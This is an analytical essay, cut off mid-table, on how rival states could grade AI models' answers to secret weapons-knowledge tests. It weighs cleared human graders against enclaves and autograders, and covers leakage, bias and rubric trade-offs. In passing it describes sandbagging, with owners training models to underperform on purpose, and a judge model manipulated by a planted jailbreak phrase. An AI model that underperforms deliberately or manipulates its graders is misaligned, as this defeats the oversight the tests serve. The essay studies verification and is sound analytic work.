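# Cleared human experts as graders of AI models between rival states

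## The grading problem and who could do the grading

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI models for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Some of these tests ask for long written answers, which an expert may have to grade. If the subject is secret, this requires a cleared grader, an expert whom a government has vetted to handle secret material. Grading is much harder to arrange when one state tests a rival state's model, because someone has to read one country's secret questions alongside the output of the other country's model, and both governments have to accept the grade.

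Suppose a state wants to know whether a rival's newest model could help a small group make a chemical weapon. The first state's weapons scientists write two hundred questions. Some have a single right answer, but many require judgement, such as why a production step failed, what a group without the proper equipment might do instead, or which of four plans would get furthest. The scientists also draw on classified work to write reference answers, which form the answer key. The testing state, which holds the secret questions and answers, is the evaluator. The state or company whose model is under test is the model owner. The evaluator will not show the owner the questions, because they would reveal what its scientists consider important and the owner could train the model to do badly on them. The owner will not hand over the model. The model's replies are also sensitive, since a good reply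 to one of the harder questions is several pages of weapons advice.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this conflict in set notation. Each party has a private set P of things it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R of things it needs from the other to carry out or support the test. With M for the model owner and E for the evaluator, there is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to withhold (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty) or the reverse (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual.

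A weapons test gives clear examples of both overlaps. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators need a version without safety training, which does not refuse harmful requests, and owners have good reason to limit access to that version. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for evaluators to keep their test questions secret. Questions that reach the owner can end up in training data, which ruins the test, and questions about national security may do harm if they leak. The worry about training data already affects ordinary commercial testing. Because of it, the testers of OpenAI's o3 model used only a "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and held back the fully private one. The rubric, the written list of points that earn marks, also needs protection, because a developer who knows the scoring rules can build a model to satisfy them.

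Grading requires someone to read the model's answers, which the owner wants to protect, and usually the answer key and rubric, which the evaluator wants to protect. A grader who works for either government therefore sees material that the other would prefer to keep secret.

### What a program or a judge model can mark

Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and special hardware to solve the mutual privacy problem. One tool is the secure enclave, hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data so that neither party can read the other's inputs. The owner loads the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator loads the questions and the answer key. The agreed code puts the questions to the model, compares the replies with the answer key and releases a single figure, such as the share of correct answers. The evaluation would be double-blind, since the owner could not see the questions and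 the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Code can easily grade multiple-choice questions, because it only has to check whether two letters match. It can also grade an answer that is a number or the name of a substance if the evaluator lists the acceptable spellings. But it can't reliably grade free text. In a harmless example, the key gives "the incubator ran too cold" as the reason a cell culture died, and the model writes that the temperature dropped below what the cells tolerate. The two answers mean the same thing, but an exact match fails. Matching on keywords can accept wrong answers, since an answer can mention the incubator and the cold and still draw the wrong conclusion. A long answer may also be right on nine steps and wrong on the tenth in a way that makes the other nine useless, or it may describe a workable route that the people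 who wrote the key never thought of.

An autograder, a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric, partly solves this problem. It can recognise a paraphrase, and it could run inside the enclave so that no person reads anything. But on specialised weapons questions it may not know enough to tell a sound but unusual method from a plausible but unsound one, and it may give credit for fluent, confident prose that contains a fatal mistake. A commercial model may also refuse to process the material.

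Rival states have additional reasons to doubt autograders. A Chinese owner would have little reason to accept a score from an American judge model, or vice versa. An owner who knew which judge model the evaluator planned to use could also train its own model to write answers that this judge tends to underrate. Experiments are needed to measure how often autograders fail in practice. The case for human graders rests on the suspicion that, on the hardest and most secret questions, autograders fail too often for a government to rely heavily on the result.

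Human graders have to read the decrypted answers on a screen, and the enclave can't keep the answers secret once they are displayed.

### Four ways to staff the grading

The simplest arrangement is for the evaluator's own cleared staff to do the grading. The answer key stays with the people who wrote it, and the experts best able to judge the answers see them. For the model's owner, this is close to the worst option, because a rival's weapons scientists read the model's uncensored output and the owner cannot check their grades without the key.

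If the owner's own staff do the grading, the model's answers stay with the owner, who need not fear that they will teach a rival anything. But the evaluator has to hand over the rubric and probably the answer key, then trust the grades the owner reports. A government might accept this for questions it is willing to use once and give up, but it seems unlikely to do so for questions that draw on its best classified work.

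A joint panel consists of graders from both rival states who mark the same answers, presumably in a guarded facility. It is meant to produce a score that both governments will accept, since each side's experts can watch the other's and object immediately to an unreasonable mark. It also exposes the most secret information of any grading arrangement, because graders from each country see the other's secrets and return home with that knowledge.

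A neutral panel from a third country or an international body is meant to deal with bias and to keep each rival's experts away from the other's material. Suitable panelists would be hard to find. They would need real knowledge of weapons, which few people have outside the states that have built them, and both rivals would have to trust them with classified questions. There is also no obvious institution to employ them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret that China is not in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which a group of governments launched in November 2024 to share testing methods.

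The two states could also each mark the answers and call in a neutral expert only where their marks differ. This would reduce the number of neutral experts needed and the amount of material they see.

### Which way each side would lean

The owner wants a low danger score, because a high one could bring demands for restrictions, delay a release or embarrass a government that had vouched for the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar temptation for a company to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, because the two settings reward different things. The owner could get a low score with less effort by reading the rubric generously and counting every vague sentence as harmless.

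The rival has the opposite interest, because a high score gives it an argument for limits on a competitor's model, or at least for a public warning about it. Graders could show national bias, a tendency to score in their own country's interest, without acting in bad faith, if they always resolved honest doubts in the same direction. Cleared graders also depend on their own government for a clearance and often for a career.

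How much damage this does depends on how many points are open to argument. Suppose a test carries 100 rubric points and the two governments have agreed to call a model dangerous at 60 or more. Any competent reader would award 50 of the points and refuse 35, and the other 15 are arguable. If the owner's graders refuse all 15, the model scores 50 and passes as safe. If the rival's graders award them all, it scores 65 and counts as dangerous. Averaging the two scores works only when the correct score is near the middle. Here the average is 57.5, which is under the threshold. But if a disinterested expert would have awarded 12 of the 15 arguable points, the correct score was 62, and the average gives the wrong verdict because the owner's graders were 12 points too low and the rival's only 3 too high.

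The other obvious rules also favor one side. If the panel awards a point only when both sides agree, the owner's graders hold a veto and the score is 50. If either side can award a point alone, the rival's graders decide and the score is 65. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate how to settle disagreements before a joint panel marks anything, and each could work out beforehand which rule suits it. Publishing both scores might be more honest, since an outsider could see from the gap between 50 and 65 how much of the test is a matter of opinion.

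The incentives would not always run this way. An evaluator's grader might mark a correct answer down, or decline to mark it, because full marks would confirm to the owner that a dangerous method works. If each state tests the other's models, the two could also come to grade each other leniently, since each government is the owner in one test and the rival in the next. That would suit both of them but make the scores worthless to anyone else.

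### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

All this matters most for the United States and China, whose talks have only just reached the subject of testing. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI. At a second summit in Washington in late September, they named it the "super intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Protecting such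 information would be much harder for a joint panel.

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury released the text that day as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Exchanging best practices falls well short of joint grading, because each country can describe its methods in general terms without opening a model to the other, revealing a secret question or letting a foreign expert read an answer.

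Some analysts think the talks should stay at that level. In a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander argue for a regular exchange among technical experts on testing protocols and similar methods, in which neither side's actions depend on a promise from the other. They call this "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. A joint panel would not be parallel, because each state would admit the other's graders only on condition of equal treatment. MacCarthy and Schonander are responding to people who want more ambitious agreements, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American development. If the talks led to such limits, each government would want to check that the other's models complied, and the two would have to decide who grades the answers.

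Access is a more immediate obstacle. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request to use it. By July the US government was restricting the successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, but without some form of access, graders would have no answers to grade. They also recall a bilateral meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and where the discussion drifted to politics and trade. A grading panel with the same mismatch could hardly function, since its members have to be able to judge the same answer.

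Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on the subject. The most specific result concerned weapons rather than testing. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that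 neither side had explained how it would work. By then there was no clear public sign that the exchange of testing methods had begun. The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

No rival states are publicly known to have graded an AI model together, so the evidence on whether they could do it well is indirect. It comes from theoretical analyses of what graders would see, experiments comparing expert graders with autograders, and records of judges favouring their own countries. Arms-control inspectors have worked for decades inside the secret facilities of rival states, and some governments already run secret tests on models from their own companies. Budgets and clearance times give a rough idea of how much money and time joint grading would take.

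## What each grader sees and can carry away

Suppose fifty of the two hundred questions in the chemical weapons test need human graders, and the model answers each in about 600 words. Question 17 describes a production step that failed and asks for the likely cause and a remedy. The evaluator encrypts the question and loads it into the secure enclave, where the model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, and then its answer. So far only the evaluator's team has read question 17, and nobody has read the reply. Then a screen in a guarded room shows the answer to a grader, who compares it with the rubric and enters a pass or a fail. The enclave adds up the fifty marks and releases what the two governments have agreed to release.

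### The same answer in four arrangements

If the evaluator's staff do the grading, a weapons scientist from the rival state reads the model's answers, but the model's owner can't see them because they would reveal the questions. An answer about a failed production step, for example, usually restates the problem. The owner could ask to see a few graded answers afterwards, but the evaluator could never safely use those questions again.

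If the owner's staff do the grading, the owner learns question 17 and roughly what the evaluator considers a correct answer, and the evaluator has to trust the fifty marks. As a partial remedy, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors could watch the owner's researchers run the test if governments doubt that enclaves are secure. They consider this better than letting the owner report its own results, but they warn that inspectors with enough access to be useful also create security risks. An inspector watching the grading can confirm that nobody swapped the model or changed a mark. But to judge whether answer 17 deserved to fail, the inspector has to read it, which discloses the answer to a foreign official.

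On a joint panel, graders from both states read the question and the answer, and their discussion may reveal more than the text does. For example, the evaluator's grader might pass an answer, which raises the danger score, while the owner's grader fails it because she thinks its remedy wouldn't work. The evaluator's grader knows from a classified experiment that it would. He can explain why and give away the result, or keep quiet and lose the point. Even if he only insists that the remedy works, she learns that a rival has some reason to believe in a method she had dismissed.

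Using a neutral panel means showing both rivals' material to experts from a third country. If that country has never had a weapons programme, they may go home knowing things that nobody there knew before. Both rivals' intelligence services would also have good reason to approach the graders afterwards, because each grader would know what the other side wanted to hide.

The table assumes that the enclave works and that the governments show graders no more than they need.

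| | Evaluator's own staff | Owner's own staff | Joint panel | Neutral panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Evaluator only | Evaluator and owner | Both states | Evaluator and neutral graders |
| Answer key | Evaluator only | Evaluator, and the owner unless it gets only a rubric | Evaluator, and the owner unless it gets only a rubric | Evaluator and neutral graders |
| Model's answer | Evaluator only | Owner only | Both states | Neutral graders only |
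| Reasoning trace | Nobody, or the evaluator if the owner consents | Owner only | Nobody, or both states if the owner consents | Nobody, or neutral graders if the owner consents |
| Model's identity | Both governments; graders need not know | Both governments and probably the graders | Both governments; graders may guess | Both governments; graders need not know |
| Total score | Both governments | Both governments | Both governments | Both governments |

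The reasoning trace is the item most open to negotiation. A grader can mark an answer without it, but the evaluator will want to see it because it may contain signs of sandbagging, where an owner trains a model to do badly on purpose. The owner has stronger reasons to hide the trace than the answer, because the trace records how the model solves problems and may be much longer.

The governments need to know the model's identity, meaning which company made it and which version it is, because a test of the wrong version is worthless. Scher and Thiergart describe how an enclave could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in use. Graders don't need to know the identity, and concealing it may reduce bias, but a grader who reads fifty long answers might recognise the model's style.

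### The secrets at risk

A grader can learn from the choice of questions as well as their content. If thirty of the fifty concern one production step, the grader can infer that the evaluator's scientists expect a small group to get stuck there. A subject that never comes up may be one they have overlooked. The answer key adds the solution and sometimes a hint of how the evaluator found it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the partner. They think research on verification methods and shared protocols may suit rivals better.

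An evaluator can also use its questions to spy on the owner. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, which an Oxford group published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The result may expose a weakness in the owner's military. A chemical weapons test could hide similar questions about the owner's detectors or protective equipment. The owner will want someone to check for such questions before the test begins, but its own staff can't do this without seeing the evaluator's other questions. Harack and colleagues suggest that third-party states or institutions might get somewhat more access to the private test material because they are neutral. That would help the owner, but the evaluator would have to trust another group of foreigners with all its questions.

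The rival learns from the answers how capable the model is and, from the wrong ones, where it still fails. The chemist who marks an answer may also learn a method that the model has found and the evaluator's chemists didn't already know.

A rival that had enough of the model's answers could use them to help train a copy. Developers already train some models on the output of others, a technique called distillation, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how powerful distillation could become. If the evaluator asked the model all two hundred questions ten times each, and each answer ran to 600 words, the answers would total 1.2 million words. The traces could add several times as much. The rival would need the text as a file, because nobody could memorise that much.

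### The legal bar on nuclear data

On nuclear questions, the American government would face legal limits as well as security concerns. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Officials may not give a person access until the government has investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty and decided that access won't endanger the common defense and security. A Chinese clearance wouldn't meet this requirement. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data to help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life.

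The Act does let a president approve some sharing under a formal agreement for cooperation, which goes to Congress for review. A country receiving weapons data must be making a substantial contribution to the mutual defense, and one receiving weapon design information must also have made substantial progress on its own atomic weapons. The United States shares such information with Britain on this basis. China has made that progress but is not an ally. A 1990s amendment added a narrower route for data needed to verify a treaty, again under an agreement for cooperation. A treaty on AI testing might conceivably use this route, but none exists.

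The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who produced the data. If a Chinese model wrote an accurate account of part of a weapon design, American officials could treat that account as Restricted Data. An American grader might then be unable to discuss it lawfully with a Chinese grader, even though a Chinese model wrote it.

Using graders from neutral countries raises a different legal problem. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China have promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them, and nearly every plausible neutral country has none. Showing a neutral country's experts a nuclear answer key would invite the accusation that the two powers had broken that promise.

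Most chemical and biological secrets fall under ordinary classification rules, which in the United States rest largely on presidential orders, so a president has more freedom to release them than to release nuclear secrets. A joint panel would probably have to leave out nuclear weapons and begin with chemistry or biology.

### Fifty marks and thirty thousand words

The official result of a test can contain very little information. A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Fifty marks released individually carry at most 50 bits. If the enclave releases only the total, which can be any whole number from 0 to 50, it releases at most log2(51), or about 5.7 bits. If the governments only need to know whether the total reached an agreed threshold, one bit is enough.

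These are upper limits. If everybody expects the model to pass about 80 percent of the questions, and each result is independent of the others, a mark carries only about 0.72 bits. Fifty marks then carry about 36 bits, and the total score carries about 3.5 bits.

Harack and colleagues would confine human assessors to this kind of narrow channel. The owner and the evaluator would set up a data center in a neutral place, and both would check and monitor its hardware, staff and physical security. The owner would have to approve each piece of material an assessor saw. The assessor would then send one bit per judgement to both governments at once. They leave open how to send it, but one suggestion is a flag that observers could watch from far outside the building.

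A limit on the information in one release doesn't hold for a series of them. If the evaluator tests ten versions of the model on the same fifty questions, the ten totals can carry up to 57 bits, more than a single set of itemised marks. Corrections can also reveal individual marks. If the panel throws out question 17 after a dispute and publishes a new total for the other 49, anyone can subtract the new total from the old one to get the model's mark on question 17. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the website War on the Rocks, raises the same worry about monitoring computer chips. A sequence of summary reports, each harmless, could show an outsider the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. He adds that a state has to consider what a rival might later infer from stored data with better analytical tools.

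A grader could also use the marks to send a message. In the earlier example, 15 of the test's 100 rubric points were arguable. If the governments published every point separately, a grader who controlled those 15 could encode 15 bits in them without giving any mark that a colleague could call wrong. If they published only the total, the grader could shift it to one of 16 values, which is four bits. This matters most if the graders are living in isolation and have no other way to reach their government.

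These figures cover only what leaves through the official channel, and the graders take in far more. Fifty answers of 600 words come to 30,000 words. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because a reader can guess much of it from what came before. At that rate, the fifty answers contain about 150,000 bits. A grader who remembered one percent of that would leave with about 1,500 bits, over 250 times the most that the total score can carry. The governments can agree on the size of the official result, but they can't limit what a grader remembers.

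The number of bits doesn't show how much a memory is worth. Ten bits are enough to pick one substance out of a list of a thousand. If answer 17 names an unexpected substance that solves the problem, a chemist will remember it without trying, even if the rest of the 30,000 words could have come from a textbook. A person without training would soon forget most of the material. An expert already knows most of it and has only a few new things to remember, so the people best able to grade are also likely to carry away the most.

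### What the usual safeguards stop

Guards can ban phones, cameras and outgoing paper from the room. This largely removes the danger of copying, since nobody can leave with 1.2 million words. Graders can still remember what they read, though, and without notes they may not apply the same standard to every answer. They could write on paper that stays in the room until both sides watch a guard burn it. The host would have to avoid reading the notes first, since they show what surprised the grader.

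Escorts keep visiting graders out of places that have nothing to do with the test. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors at a sensitive site may notice things beyond their task without meaning to, and they advise states to keep AI hardware away from such sites. The same advice applies to grading rooms, since an escort has little to protect in a plain building far from any laboratory. An escort who stands close enough to watch the grader work can also read the screen, which exposes the answer being graded to one more person.

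Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the material. If each pair has one grader from each state, neither can easily photograph the screen or alter a mark without the other's help. But the rule also doubles the number of people who read the material. In the owner's or the evaluator's facility, where all the graders work for one government, a pair of colleagues reassures the other government much less.

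Exit review means that guards search the graders as they leave and officials read anything they have written. If graders have to explain their marks, an official may strike out a sentence before the report goes out, and the grader learns from the deletion which sentence mattered. A form that records only passes and fails avoids this, but leaves no explanation for a disputed mark. The officials could also ask departing graders what they remember. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviewing AI staff to detect violations of an agreement, but caution that the method depends on how well people can lie. A grader who has learned something valuable has good reason to say he has forgotten it.

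Splitting the questions among graders limits what any one of them sees. Suppose there are fifty answers and ten graders, five from each state, and each answer is read by one grader from each state. Each grader then reads ten answers, or 6,000 words instead of 30,000. This helps if one grader talks too much or sells what he knows. It doesn't help against a government that debriefs all five of its graders when they come home, because together they have read all fifty answers. Splitting works better on a neutral panel whose members come from different countries and have no common employer, although a determined rival could still approach them one by one.

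The panel could go further and split each answer into parts, so that no grader sees a whole method. This would make grading less accurate, because a grader who reads only steps one to three can't know that a mistake in step ten makes them useless. The questions that need human judgement tend to be those whose parts depend on one another.

Harack and colleagues also consider restricting assessors after the work is over. A moderate version would bar them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. An extreme version would have them live and work for years in isolated places that the owner could check. Assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their term and do less sensitive work while the restrictions lasted. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version is unworkable in most cases and would reserve it for a crisis that nothing else could resolve. Even the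 moderate version suits cleared graders badly, because most people who know enough to mark these answers work for a state, and a ban on government employment would end their careers.

### Why a safer rubric grades worse

The evaluator can also protect its secrets by leaving them out of the rubric it gives graders, much as a host under managed access in arms control may cover sensitive items before inspectors enter. But graders can use a rubric to tell right answers from wrong ones only if it reveals something about which answers are right.

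A harmless question of the same form as question 17 can be used to measure this. The model has to say why a brewer's fermentation stopped halfway. There are eight plausible causes, all equally likely to someone who doesn't know the answer, and the evaluator's scientists have found that the true cause is a lack of zinc. Anyone who reads a rubric that awards the point only for zinc learns which of the eight causes is right, which is log2(8), or 3 bits. If the rubric accepts any missing nutrient, which covers two of the eight causes, it reveals only 2 bits, but a model that guesses at random earns the point a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. A rubric that accepts four of the causes reveals 1 bit and rewards half of the guesses. If it accepts any plausible cause, it reveals nothing and rewards every guess.

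A rubric that accepts k of n equally likely answers reveals log2(n/k) bits and gives a random guess a k/n chance of passing. Each bit the evaluator withholds therefore doubles that chance.

A model that knows the answers to 20 of 50 such questions and guesses at the other 30 should score about 24 under the exact rubric, since about four of its guesses will be correct. Under the rubric that accepts half the causes, it should score 35. If the governments had agreed to call a model dangerous at 30, the vaguer rubric would give a false alarm. It also makes models harder to tell apart. A better model that knows 40 of the answers should score about 41 under the exact rubric and 45 under the vaguer one, so the gap between the two models shrinks from about 17 points to 10.

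Real graders bring their own knowledge, which weakens this result. A chemist who already knows the true cause can mark correctly from even a vague rubric. But the evaluator is trying to protect knowledge that it hopes the rival's graders don't have. And if two experts mark from their own knowledge and disagree, they have no shared document to settle the matter. People who have read the answers can also work out a hidden key from the marks. If the evaluator's grader passes the answer that names zinc and fails the one that names temperature, everyone in the room learns that the key is zinc.

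Sometimes an evaluator can explain the useful part of what they know without the secret part. In their paper on cooperation between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive facts about weapons. A rubric can also be shared without revealing secrets when checking an answer is much simpler than finding it, for example when the result is a number that any competent chemist could confirm. Code can already mark many questions of that kind. Long answers about failed steps and improvised substitutes are harder to separate from the secrets behind them.

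### The dispute over people and code

Since no safeguard deals with what graders remember, some researchers would keep people out of the checking wherever they can. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification* (Lawfare, April), argues that people notice a great deal and can recall it later, while programmers can write code that stores and transmits only what the task requires. All sides can inspect the code down to the byte before it runs, but they can't inspect a person that way.

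Harack thinks confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on current versions to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in. To protect those, he proposes a neutral data center overseen by both sides, combined with cryptographic records that would let an owner prove later what it had computed. He estimates that a full verification system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

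His argument compares people with code that works as intended, but people and code also fail differently. A grader leaks slowly and incompletely, and both governments know who was in the room. A broken enclave could leak every question, the whole answer key and the model's weights, word for word, and perhaps nobody would notice. For a state that mainly fears theft of the weights, a few foreign graders who see fifty answers may be the smaller risk. An evaluator that mainly wants to protect its answer key has less reason to prefer human graders, because a single remembered line of the key may be all the rival wants.

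Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, say in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that human inspectors could start now. Under their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and they could question employees and examine hardware. Most companies already record much of this information, so inspectors could use the existing monitoring systems and have AI agents help them read the records. Choussat and Khoja concede that the hardware now available couldn't withstand a determined state, which might extract its secret keys or flip its bits with a laser, but they say a slowdown agreement doesn't have to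 wait for better hardware.

Baker and colleagues partly support them on timing. In a RAND working paper, they find that methods based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while methods based on chips will probably remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. But by methods based on people they mean whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, none of which requires a foreign expert to read weapons advice.

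Choussat and Khoja answer the secrecy problem by arguing that AI companies leak anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, states can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers have many ways in, so inspectors would learn little that a rival couldn't steal. This argument has some force for the secrets of the model's owner. An owner that had already admitted rival inspectors to its offices, with access to its code and messages, would lose little more by letting a few graders read fifty answers. But graders, unlike inspectors of a whole lab, also have to bring the evaluator's secrets with them, and loose security at AI companies isn't evidence of how well a government guards its weapons research.

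The inspectors would also have an easier thing to judge. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a forbidden training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. It is much harder to tell whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a small group make a weapon. Choussat and Khoja's plan would still require some judgments of that kind, because inspectors would measure how much a model's abilities grow in the later stages of training and block its release if it improves too much. A program could do most of the measuring for general skills, but somebody would have to mark the answers that test knowledge of weapons.

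Daley is more pessimistic about inspection. He argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, so a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive access and makes the fear of spying worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China on declaring large training runs, but the same cycle could easily start in a grading room. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging might ask for the reasoning traces, and the owner might refuse because the traces would help a rival train a copy. Critics in the evaluator's capital could then say that the low score proves nothing, which would lead the evaluator to ask for more access.

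To slow this cycle, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, and testers should measure how much it leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines the results with other data. He writes that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture." The fifty marks could meet this standard because both governments can count the bits, but the graders' memories couldn't. Daley still wants human judges for the most sensitive work on testing how an agreement could fail. They would sit on a panel that is suitably cleared or that both sides trust, which would protect its methods and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. He admits that some leakage is unavoidable and that politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963, politicians rather than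 seismologists set the numbers when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven.

A jointly built AI judge might let the states avoid choosing between foreign graders and simple code. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that both states trust to run a whole evaluation inside secure hardware and release only a result that isn't sensitive. In November 2024, they gave such systems a medium chance of being feasible, within one to four years. They note that a model capable enough to do the work may not be trustworthy, and that it would need better resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Jailbreaks are a particular risk in grading because the judge would have to read thousands of words written by the rival's model. The owner could have trained that model to slip in a phrase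 that makes the judge give a low mark, though a human grader might only find the phrase odd.

Harack and colleagues suggest that people could fill in while automated tests are still under development, make final judgements that narrow tests can't, check the automated results for flaws, and step in when a test raises an alarm or one state challenges its outcome. They doubt that a person can add much to software when checking a huge training data set, but they are more hopeful about material short enough for someone to read and understand. A 600-word answer is clearly short enough. Governments also have some experience of examining a foreign company's secrets under guard, since Microsoft and Huawei have let them inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms.

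A grading panel could let code mark whatever it can and call people in only for disputed answers. If code settled 45 of the fifty answers and graders read the other five, they would see 3,000 words instead of 30,000. This would protect secrets less than the word count suggests, because code is most likely to fail on unusual answers, such as one using a method that isn't in the answer key, and those are the answers each government would least like the other's experts to read.

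## Experiments comparing expert and automated graders

Letting a rival's experts read the answers that code can't mark is worth the loss of secrecy only if people mark those answers better than a language model would. Researchers have trouble testing this because, on open-ended questions, the experts' own marks are usually the best available standard. If an autograder and an expert disagree, the autograder counts as wrong even when the expert made the mistake. Researchers can, however, measure how often two experts give the same answer the same mark, called inter-rater agreement, and check whether an autograder agrees with an expert about as often.

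### How far two graders agree

Suppose graders A and B both mark the fifty chemistry answers as pass or fail, with these results.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

They agree on the 24 answers that both passed and the 16 that both failed, which is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. That figure flatters them, since two people marking at random would also agree fairly often. A passed 60 percent of the answers and B passed 56 percent. If they had scattered the same number of passes blindly, both would have passed about 0.60 × 0.56, or 33.6 percent, of the answers, and both would have failed 0.40 × 0.44, or 17.6 percent. Luck alone would have produced 51.2 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the graders covered:

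κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

When passes are rare, the same 80 percent agreement can reflect much worse grading. Suppose the model is weaker, and both graders pass the same two answers and fail the same 38, while each passes five that the other fails. They still agree on 40 of the 50, but chance alone would give 76 percent agreement, so kappa falls to 0.17. Of the twelve answers that at least one grader passed, they agreed on two. A test for dangerous knowledge could easily produce results like these, because governments want to notice when a model first begins to answer the hard questions.

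*JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, a set of medical questions with detailed rubrics. Two physicians each judged whether models' answers met 911 rubric items, and they agreed on 75.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.512. They disagreed on about 24 items in every hundred, compared with the 15 points out of 100 that the two governments could argue over in the first section's example, even though the physicians had no obvious national stake in the outcome.

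Agreement also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. If every item has a right verdict and two equally accurate graders make mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which for accuracy q happens q² + (1 − q)² of the time. Agreement of 75.6 percent then implies an accuracy of about 86 percent. A majority vote of three such graders would be right on about 95 percent of items, and a vote of five on about 98 percent. Real panels would gain less, because experts who learned from the same textbooks share some mistakes, and some items have no clear right verdict.

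### The RAND experiment

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has compared autograders with people on tasks that include sensitive biology. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) started from four sets of answers that experts had already marked.

| Set | Answers | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school pupils | Two or three experienced essay graders, on a scale of 1 to 6 |
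| BioTAQ | 48 long answers about techniques for engineering bacteria | Three doctoral-level biologists, using lists of 1 to 22 items |
| TwistDNA | 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence from a supplier | One of three doctoral-level biologists, on a scale of 0 to 6 |
| HarmBench | 596 replies to requests for harmful help | Three people, who each decided whether the model had complied |

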